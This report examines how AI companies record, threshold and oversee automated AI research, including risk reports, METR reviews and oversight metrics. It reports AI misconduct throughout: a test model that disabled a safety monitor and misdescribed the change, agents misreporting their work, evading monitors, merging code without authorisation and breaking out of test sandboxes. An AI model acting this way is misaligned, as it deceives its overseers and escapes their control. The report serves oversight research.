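Asking the agent what it did is the easiest way to fill in a record, but the agent's answer can hide sabotage. In one test by Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the monitor searched for, which left the monitor unable to detect anything. It then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" to avoid the memory problem, so a record based on its report would list a routine repair.

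The researchers had trained that model to do damage, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary models mislead. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card as reporting that the company's new model gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. At the lower rate, a thousand summaries would still include 46 dishonest ones. An agent can also be honestly mistaken, for example when it reports that a test passed although the test never ran.

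The agent's written reasoning provides a partial check, but it may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall.

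The safest course is to take the facts from software that the agent cannot control, which can record the commands the agent ran, the files before and after, the test results and the hashes of the data. In the case of the safety monitor, comparing the files before and after the repair would have shown that two functions now returned empty lists. The blog post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, asks companies to at least log all internal use of their frontier models and analyse the logs. OpenAI has since gone further with Astra, monitoring all the model's tool use inside the company and alerting people who can stop it. The agent's own explanation still belongs in the record, since it may be the only evidence of why the agent chose one option over another, but the company should label it as the agent's account and keep it separate from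 what the software recorded.

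## Thresholds and risk reports

With good records, a company can find out afterwards what went wrong with a model. It also has to write down thresholds in advance, which are capabilities or rates of progress that trigger further safeguards or a stop, because once it reaches one it will have strong reasons to carry on. In risk reports, developers state whether they have reached their thresholds and argue from stated evidence how large the risks from their models are.

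### Risk reports and safety cases

Risk reports resemble an older document, the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. The operator breaks a broad claim, such as "the crew can survive a gas leak", into smaller claims about detectors, valves and escape routes, and supports each with tests or calculations.

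An operator may not go ahead unless its safety case establishes a particular conclusion, whereas a risk report estimates how large a risk is, and a high estimate need not lead to any action. A safety case also covers one system in one use, while Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Its August 2026 report revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

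For each danger, Anthropic estimates how much risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. Readers need both estimates because the added risk can be small when competitors' systems are just as dangerous. The company also weighs benefits, and in February 2026 it judged that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", partly because being at the frontier lets it do useful things.

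Anthropic first tried the format in a pilot report on whether the models it had deployed by summer 2025 might cause harm on their own initiative. It published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. Reviews matter because whoever writes such a report usually wants its argument to succeed. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed serious design flaws.

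### The three companies' thresholds for AI research

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. For the normal rate, it uses both the pace it would expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

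Anthropic gives an example of the doubling. If the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, two such years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. The table gives OpenAI's from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

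| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What it triggers | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles with AI as a substantial cause | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests, attacks on its own safeguards, externally reviewed risk reports | Covered, since the threshold concerns the company's own research |
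| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Covers significant agents that only staff use |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Applies during development |
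| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of a safety case | Covers large-scale internal use as well as release |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Stronger security and a review of a safety case | Covers large-scale internal use as well as release |

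All three companies apply their thresholds to internal use in some form, but the thresholds differ widely. If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, that would far exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed that OpenAI treats as critical. Whether it would meet Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what "substantially" means.

The consequences differ even more. OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is mostly research, testing and record-keeping. Anthropic also thinks every developer in the industry should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. In Anthropic's view, developers should also consider that AI systems could have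 manipulated the evidence, because those systems may by then be doing much of the analysis.

Such an argument would be a safety case, even if it isn't called one. Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to producing one. It makes some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

### February 2026: an argument that rested on a survey

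Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Its argument about automated research had four premises, some of them unstated:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of improvements to the tools around it.
2. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot automate all of AI research.
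3. AI will be able to automate AI research no later than research in other dangerous fields, such as weapons development.
4. As long as no model can fully automate research, a catastrophe from automated research is very unlikely.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low. It thought the same would be true if all developers had models and practices like its own.

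Anthropic's tests gave little support to the claim about entry-level researchers. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of internal research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another set, where Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard programming problems, but a person can be a useful junior researcher without solving them all. Anthropic acknowledged that its claim was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

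Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The main question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought this more likely than not. Staff explained that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. These reasons are specific and believable, and are probably better evidence than the count of answers.

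METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed the argument and noted that five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic chose whom to follow up with by how much risk their answers implied, it could find mistakes that made the model look too capable but not mistakes that made it look too weak. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard to change their minds.

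The available answers were also too coarse. The lowest probability a participant could choose was "under 50%", so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as 16 people who thought it impossible. A 40% chance that a model can replace junior researchers would hardly justify calling a risk very low. The wording may have influenced the answers too. Staff read at the start of the survey that the company would use it to help rule the higher safety level in or out, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing a minor problem. As in the Nimrod case, the people gathering the evidence had told everyone what they expected to find.

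METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue the point and support it with comparisons between fields. Its disagreement with the last premise matters more for the future. Progress could become dangerously fast without full automation if AI took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Suppose choosing the direction takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does the rest almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, staff could then work up to ten times as fast. Under Redwood Research's rough formula for progress, models would improve about 2.7 times as fast, even though no model could replace the people choosing the direction.

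METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had also been using the model internally before its release, when there was no record of public use to rely on. A risk report has to justify a decision with the evidence available when the company makes it, and this one did not.

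METR recommended using neutral wording and a larger sample, and letting staff give any percentage or at least adding an option such as "under 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to report figures that might give earlier warning, such as research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time the review came out.

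### August 2026: just below the line

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Unlike February's argument, this one concerned the pace of research as well as what a model could replace, so it addressed the possibility of large acceleration without full automation.

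ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the 186-page document as rating the danger from automated research "low" with less conviction than before, partly because the company's best tests based on set tasks no longer distinguished between strong models. The February rating had been "very low". In the same report, Anthropic retroactively worsened its assessment of a risk from chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. A company can write an honest rating and still be wrong because one of its safeguards has failed without anyone noticing.

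METR found a less certain assessment in an unredacted version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

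At 1.97 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as 23.6 months did before, 11 days short of the 24-month threshold. No available method can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The public statement probably matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it didn't let readers tell whether the company was at 1.3 or 1.97, which anyone deciding how urgently to prepare for the threshold would need to know.

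In November METR published its review of the August argument. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to give people time to act before the risk becomes high. But the review came out just over 16 weeks after 15 July. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about 32 weeks.

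Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's wider assessment of Anthropic's acceleration to keep useful details from competitors. That may justify withholding a description of a new training method, but it is a weaker reason for withholding how close a company's central estimate is to its own threshold, since a competitor could do little with that number.

### When a company measures its own distance

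Anthropic's public position changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares. The 26 October version of its prospectus did not mention that the company was close to the threshold. On 2 November, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. It had not yet found that any current model met the threshold, but on 10 November it announced that it had reached it.

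Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card covers one model and the decision concerns where the company's research is heading. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the company had reached the threshold because of its rate of progress.

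The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, so the company did not have to wait for a finished model as proof. This is a strength, especially for a company that has been late to notice earlier accelerations. Outsiders could also judge for themselves because the policy's wording is public. Four days before the announcement, Cotra compared METR's findings with that wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can also face lawsuits, a penalty that does not exist for an optimistic sentence in a voluntary risk report.

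But Anthropic chose the indicators, interpreted its own definition and controlled what the public could see. The definition can be read in more than one way. METR's central guess was that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and that AI alone accounted for a factor of about 1.7. If the "rate we'd expect" means the old trend, a doubling with AI as a substantial cause meets the threshold. If it means the rate the company would now expect without AI, given the staff and computing power it has since added, AI has to double progress by itself, and 1.7 is not enough. People could disagree in good faith about which reading is right, and a company that would prefer not to have reached the threshold can choose the one that suits it.

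The announcement's effects are also hard to identify. One measure listed for the threshold is to make the company's own attacks on its safeguards better at finding weaknesses than its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. The work concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, which do little to control agents that help to build the next model. Anthropic was also considering changing its policy to preserve human control over research, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating its research"; 杨, 2026). It had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding.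 Three weeks after the announcement, the July version of the policy was still in force.

Anthropic paused general releases, as Eadicicco reported on 30 November, and delayed its next training run. These steps went further than the measures the company had listed for the threshold. They may well have been the right decisions, but nobody reading the policy in October could have predicted them or known which threshold would trigger them.

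A threshold that a company measures for itself is therefore somewhat useful as a public definition, because outsiders can argue about whether the company has met it, but it is much less useful as a restraint. Anthropic could say it was below the threshold in August and past it in November, and outsiders without access to the private figures could not tell how much of the change came from faster research and how much from a new judgement about the same evidence.

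### What a sound threshold and report need

A threshold should be based on a quantity that two competent people would measure in the same way. "Double the rate of progress" is better than "substantially faster", but it still doesn't specify which tests to use, which months to compare or which models to include. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A company should choose its method before it knows the result, and publish that method. When it adopts a new measure, it should keep reporting the old one for a while.

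The company then has to allow for error. Suppose its estimates of the acceleration are typically off by about 0.3 in either direction, which is roughly what METR's confidence interval implies. If it acts only when the estimate reaches two, it has an even chance of missing a true doubling. To catch a true doubling 95% of the time, it has to act when the estimate reaches about 1.5. This lower threshold would cause false alarms, since a company whose true acceleration was only 1.5 would trigger it about half the time. By this standard, Anthropic should have acted well before its indicator reached 1.97.

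A specific person has to decide by a fixed date whether the company has reached the threshold, and give reasons. If the policy leaves this to "the company", the company can delay the decision until it is convenient. The person deciding should not be someone whose next model depends on the answer. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A policy could instead require a review whenever an estimate falls within the margin of error of the threshold, so that nobody has to make an awkward request.

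The consequence should also be clear before anyone knows who will bear it. It doesn't have to be a complete stop. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. That would also deal with large acceleration short of full automation, because a company could tighten its controls in steps as the pace rose. An early threshold might read as follows:

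> If the median estimate from three published methods is that progress over the past six months was at least 1.5 times the 2024 rate, the head of safety has ten days to declare the threshold reached or publish reasons for not doing so. After a declaration, agents need a named person's approval to change training data or reward rules until an outside reviewer has accepted a new risk report.

The numbers in this example are arbitrary, but an employee could tell whether the company was following the rule. That would be harder to tell with the existing thresholds, except perhaps OpenAI's Critical level.

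A sound risk report should give the central estimate and the range, the evidence against its conclusion, and staff's answers from before anyone followed up with them. For each threshold, it should state how close the company is and what result would change that assessment. The company also has to date the evidence and list any stronger models it has finished since. Otherwise, a reader in November may assume that a judgement about July's models applies to the current ones. If the public version leaves out details, a reviewer who has read both versions should confirm that the public wording gives the same impression of the risk. In August, the wording "close to two, and possibly above it" would have met that standard without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

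### Dangers that a precise line can miss

Precise lines may measure the wrong thing. A company whose research has barely accelerated could still train a model with a hidden fault that damages its successors. Another could triple its pace safely if its ability to check the work kept up. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made this objection to red lines. METR's November review gives it some support, since METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its line while the risk remained low. A numerical line can also bias the measurement, because once a ratio of two has expensive consequences, staff have a reason to prefer the baseline or set of tests that keeps it at 1.9.

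Anthropic takes part of this objection seriously. It thinks nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, so its recommendations ask developers for a convincing argument and leave the method open. This lets developers respond to dangers nobody foresaw. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. The February report illustrates the problem, since the company was satisfied with an argument that METR found inadequate.

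Companies can use a precise threshold to decide when to do a closer review, and a broader argument to decide how dangerous the situation is. If the threshold is too low, the company does an unnecessary review, which takes some staff time and perhaps causes a few weeks' delay. Without a threshold, a company may never have to do a review at all. The company can still act on dangers below the threshold, and its risk reports should cover them.

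The objection is stronger against a rule that halts research automatically, because halting at the wrong threshold could cost a company billions of dollars and give the lead to a less careful competitor. A company could instead make stopping the default once it crosses the threshold, and let a named person decide to continue only after publishing the reasons. People would still have to use judgement, but the burden of proof would be on those who want to continue.

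## Whether oversight keeps up with the volume of AI work

When a threshold triggers a closer review, somebody needs the time and knowledge to carry it out. At OpenAI in August 2026, agents ran for about three workdays for every workday that research staff put in, and staff could not have checked all of the agents' output line by line. Chan and colleagues define people as having oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want. A company can use this definition to assess whether its checking is keeping up. An executive who can cancel any training run but cannot follow the reports about it lacks full oversight, as does a junior engineer who follows everything but cannot stop any of it.

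Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much a company could provide with its present staff, expertise and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides, which may be less than its capacity because checking costs money and people neglect it. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

Suppose agents make 100 changes a week to a company's training code, and 30 of them are important enough for an expert to study. The experts have time for 25 but study 15, which leaves 15 unstudied. They could study ten of those in the time they already have, but the other five would take more people or better tools. A year later the agents make 300 changes a week, 90 of them important. AI review tools have given the experts time for 60, and they study 40. They now study almost three times as many changes as before, but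 the number of important changes left unstudied has grown from 15 to 50.

OpenAI had unused monitoring capacity when its agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running them during those tests. AISI is a specialist evaluator, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

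Demand for oversight is the hardest of these quantities to determine, because oversight slows research and costs money, and people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether demand is rising or falling and don't try to specify its absolute level.

### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Agents widen the gap most directly by working faster than people, because every experiment, script and dataset they produce adds to what somebody should review. Better agents also make fewer mistakes, which reduces the need for review, but their output can grow faster than their defect rate falls. If the defect rate drops from 4% to 2% while the number of changes rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the number of defects rises from 40 to 60.

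The company may employ fewer people who could find errors in the agents' work, and those who remain may be out of practice. The agents' results may also depend on unfamiliar mathematics or contain kinds of error that people rarely make. Faster progress makes each decision more consequential. If the next model will be a much larger step than the last one, its training run deserves more scrutiny before anyone approves it, but staff may have less time for that. Chan and colleagues add that if a handful of people can run the research, few others will be able to object to what they do.

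Automation can also help oversight keep up. A company can watch an agent continuously and keep everything it writes, which few employees would accept. AI tools can do some of the reviewing at lower cost than people, and perhaps better. Agents that do routine coding free researchers to check results, although researchers may instead spend the time making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

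Chan and colleagues compare AI research tools to high-level programming languages, which let programmers write far more complex software than they could in a processor's basic instructions. The software still mostly does what programmers intended, even though they seldom read the instructions that a compiler generates from their code. The comparison is encouraging, but a compiler follows fixed rules and programmers have had decades to learn how compilers fail, while a company's newest agent may be a few weeks old.

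### Fourteen metrics

The stronger effects will differ from company to company, and nobody can identify them without data. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems, survey metrics from staff, operational metrics from daily work, and organisational metrics from budgets, personnel records and internal rules. The table gives their judgement of how feasible each metric is and which part of oversight it helps to measure. Four of the metrics measure only how much work AI does or how fast models improve.

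| Group | Metric | Part of oversight | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks | None | High |
| Experimental | AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Demand | Moderate |
| Experimental | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Capacity | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | Demand | High |
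| Experimental | Fall in the computing needed for a given score | None | Moderate to high |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Capacity | High |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Demand, achieved | Low to moderate |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Achieved | Moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Demand, achieved | Low to moderate |
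| Operational | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Capacity, achieved | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | How computing is divided among activities | None | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Computing as a share of research spending | None | High |
| Organisational | List of what AI may do, and with what approval | Demand | Moderate to high |

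Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking oversight through permission lists, high-stakes decisions and researchers' time. Counting defects takes the most effort, but it comes closest to measuring how far oversight lags behind the volume of AI work, and a company can begin with a small sample.

### Permissions and high-stakes decisions

A permission list sets out which actions agents may take and what approval each one needs. It might let agents run experiments of up to 500 hours of chip time without approval and edit training code once a reviewer agrees, but let only the head of training approve a full training run. Drawing up the list takes little extra effort because engineers have to make these choices anyway when they give an agent access. Most of that effort goes into collecting the choices from every team, noting the exceptions and keeping the list current.

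Practice may differ from the listed rules, and approval can become a formality. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, cites figures that Anthropic published about its coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic's own engineers may be more careful than its users, but requiring a person to approve every command can evidently provide much less control than it seems to.

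Agents also exceed their permissions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and overstating their success in a similar share. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

An agent can also influence a decision that it has no permission to make. To track this, a company can add a short questionnaire to the approval form for each high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. The person responsible marks whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They also record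 how crucial AI was and how anybody checked its work. Filling in the questionnaire takes minutes, but the company first has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes.

Staff may understate AI's part in a decision to protect their reputations, or they may not know how large it was. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with a coding agent. The agent favoured a randomly assigned option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts cannot all simply have recognised the better choice. Someone in their position could honestly report that AI had only supplied analysis. A company would learn more by asking decision-makers, for a sample of decisions, to write down their preference before reading the agent's recommendation.

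### Researchers' time and defects

Software can estimate how much of the week researchers spend on activities such as writing code, directing agents or reviewing agents' output by classifying what is on their screens. The company has to build the software and persuade staff to accept it, and the software will miss any thinking that people do away from a computer.

Total review time means little unless it is compared with the amount of work. Suppose 100 researchers each spend four hours a week on review and together cover 2,000 changes, or 12 minutes per change. A year later they each spend six hours a week, but there are 8,000 changes. Total review time has risen by half, but the time per change has fallen to four and a half minutes.

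The number of minutes spent on review doesn't show whether the reviewers found anything. To find out, the company has to take a random sample of agents' finished code changes, data analyses and training-run logs, and record what kind of human review each one had and how much AI helped with that review. It then records every known defect, its severity, and whether someone found it before or after the work went into use. To do this, the company must label which parts an agent made. It must also agree on what counts as a defect, which is easy for code that crashes but harder for an analysis whose weakness may take years to appear.

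Anthropic has reported flagging problems in more than 10% of its training environments, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The problems included broken tasks and tasks that let models earn rewards by cheating. Breaking the figure down by who or what built each environment, and what review it had passed, would help show whether review made any difference.

A breakdown of defects by level of review can still mislead. Companies review their riskiest work most thoroughly, so that work may contain more defects than work nobody read. Reviewers also find defects that would otherwise go uncounted, which raises the count for reviewed work. A company can avoid both problems by randomly assigning routine changes to light or thorough review, then having the same experts examine a sample from each group. The count will still exclude defects that those experts miss.

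### Reading the metrics in pairs

Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while the defect rate in AI-made work also rose. Either trend alone could be harmless, since a company might be relying more on a system that has become more dependable, or its agents might be making more mistakes in experiments that nobody will use.

Counts of subversion, in which an AI system sabotages an experiment or hides its misbehaviour, are especially hard to interpret on their own. Suppose a company detects 10 attempts in one quarter and 20 in the next. It also tests its monitors by instructing a model to sabotage copies of real tasks, and they caught 25% of those attempts in the first quarter and 50% in the second. Dividing the detected attempts by the catch rate gives an estimate of 40 real attempts in both quarters, so the count rose because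 the monitors improved, not because the agents behaved worse. The estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as instructed ones, which may be optimistic.

Most of these metrics also lag behind events. By the time the amount of review per change has visibly fallen, some of the unreviewed work may already be part of a trained model.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

In September, Anthropic published an index of AI-led work and figures on how it oversees its agents. The agents made over a billion decisions in August, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 0.002% of them, or about 20,000 (650 a day). Each week, Anthropic also flagged about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look and sent about 50 of them to people.

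These numbers are good evidence of effort. Some filtering is unavoidable, because spending an hour on each of 100,000 transcripts would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers, while 50 transcripts would take one person a little over a week. But when only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a person, whatever makes the selection largely determines what people find out. The company should test it as carefully as the monitors.

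The 0.002% of decisions can't be compared directly with the 2% of sessions in which Zhang found severe evasion, because a session contains many decisions. If every session had 200 decisions, and each session with severe evasion had one bad decision, 0.01% of decisions would be bad, or 100,000 in a billion. This calculation shows how much lower the rate is when the same behaviour is counted by decision. It doesn't estimate what happened at Anthropic, because Zhang studied different users and a different mix of behaviour.

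The figures cannot show how many harmful actions the safeguards missed. Twenty thousand blocks could mean that agents attempted 20,000 harmful actions and the safeguards stopped them all, that agents attempted 200,000 and nine in ten succeeded, or that every block was a false alarm. The company could find the false alarms by examining the blocked actions, but to estimate the misses it has to examine the actions its safeguards allowed.

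AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. Its staff identified examples of cheating by hand, checked how many the monitor missed, and treated the monitor's count as a lower bound. Planted sabotage attempts can also show what a monitor misses, but they resemble only the dangers that somebody thought of. To find others, people have to read randomly chosen transcripts that no monitor flagged. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts contain a problem they would recognise. That still allows for up to 1,000 in every million, and reading the 3,000 at 50 a week would take more than a year.

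Old logs let a company find a known kind of failure long after it happened, though by then the harm may be done. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* notes that incidents during companies' internal tests had gone unnoticed for months.

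### Newer models are harder to monitor

Companies commonly monitor an AI agent by having another model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI interviewed 25 experts and concluded in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) that such methods largely worked, but relied on properties of present models that were likely to erode. Developers did not routinely track many of those properties, so they might not notice the loss. By December, AISI had tested for this erosion, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

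Recent models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring too?"), says GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models also succeed more often than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers explicitly tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. They also more often get past monitors that check only their actions. AISI has no figures on how common such omissions from reasoning are in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

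Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may also be getting safer. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1% of sessions and monitors catch 90% of the cases, while a newer one misbehaves in 0.5% and monitors catch half. In 100,000 sessions, the older model leaves 100 cases undetected and the newer one leaves 250. Yet detected cases fall from 900 to 250, so a company that looked only at detections would believe things had greatly improved. Companies should therefore remeasure the catch rate for each new model before comparing incident counts.

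The same trend weakens any lineage record that relies on an agent's written reasoning, because a transcript with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can do more of its thinking unseen. How much this matters depends on what else is in the record. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A file history can reveal a disabled safety monitor, but if an agent picks one of three reasonable-looking data filters for a bad reason, the commands look ordinary.

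A company can check some of these choices by running the agent again with one circumstance changed. If the agent wrote that it chose a filter for accuracy, staff can offer it equally accurate filters and see whether it still picks the same one. Each check takes time and tests only one choice. Agents take over more choices like this when a task moves from AL3 to AL4, so companies will have more to check just as the written reasoning becomes less reliable. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A company that accepted this would leave such choices to people, or to an older model whose reasoning is easier to follow, even when a newer model would probably choose better.

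## Whether people understand what they approve

A person can review and approve work without understanding it. People understand work only if they can explain what it does, why it works that way and how it could fail. In the invented record for Model 7, Tom Lind reviewed the agent's code and 50 of its calculations, and Mei Tan approved the new dataset because it raised the score cheaply. Both did their jobs, but the company didn't require either of them to know how it had trained Model 6-T, which wrote the data and was the source of the fault.

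Some staff at AI companies say they no longer follow their own work closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Two remarks are weak evidence of how common this is, but the usual measures would not reveal it. A company can measure its share of AI-led work, for example, without checking whether people could explain what they approved.

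An approver who understands little can still refuse a change that costs too much or fails a test, so Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far when they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". But such an approver will miss any fault that the tests don't catch.

### Skills that fade without use

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. The operator then needs more skill than normal, because something unusual has gone wrong, but has had less practice. People also learn how a process behaves mainly by running it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. AI companies are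 in a similar position, because many of their senior researchers learned by writing training code by hand, and new recruits may never do so.

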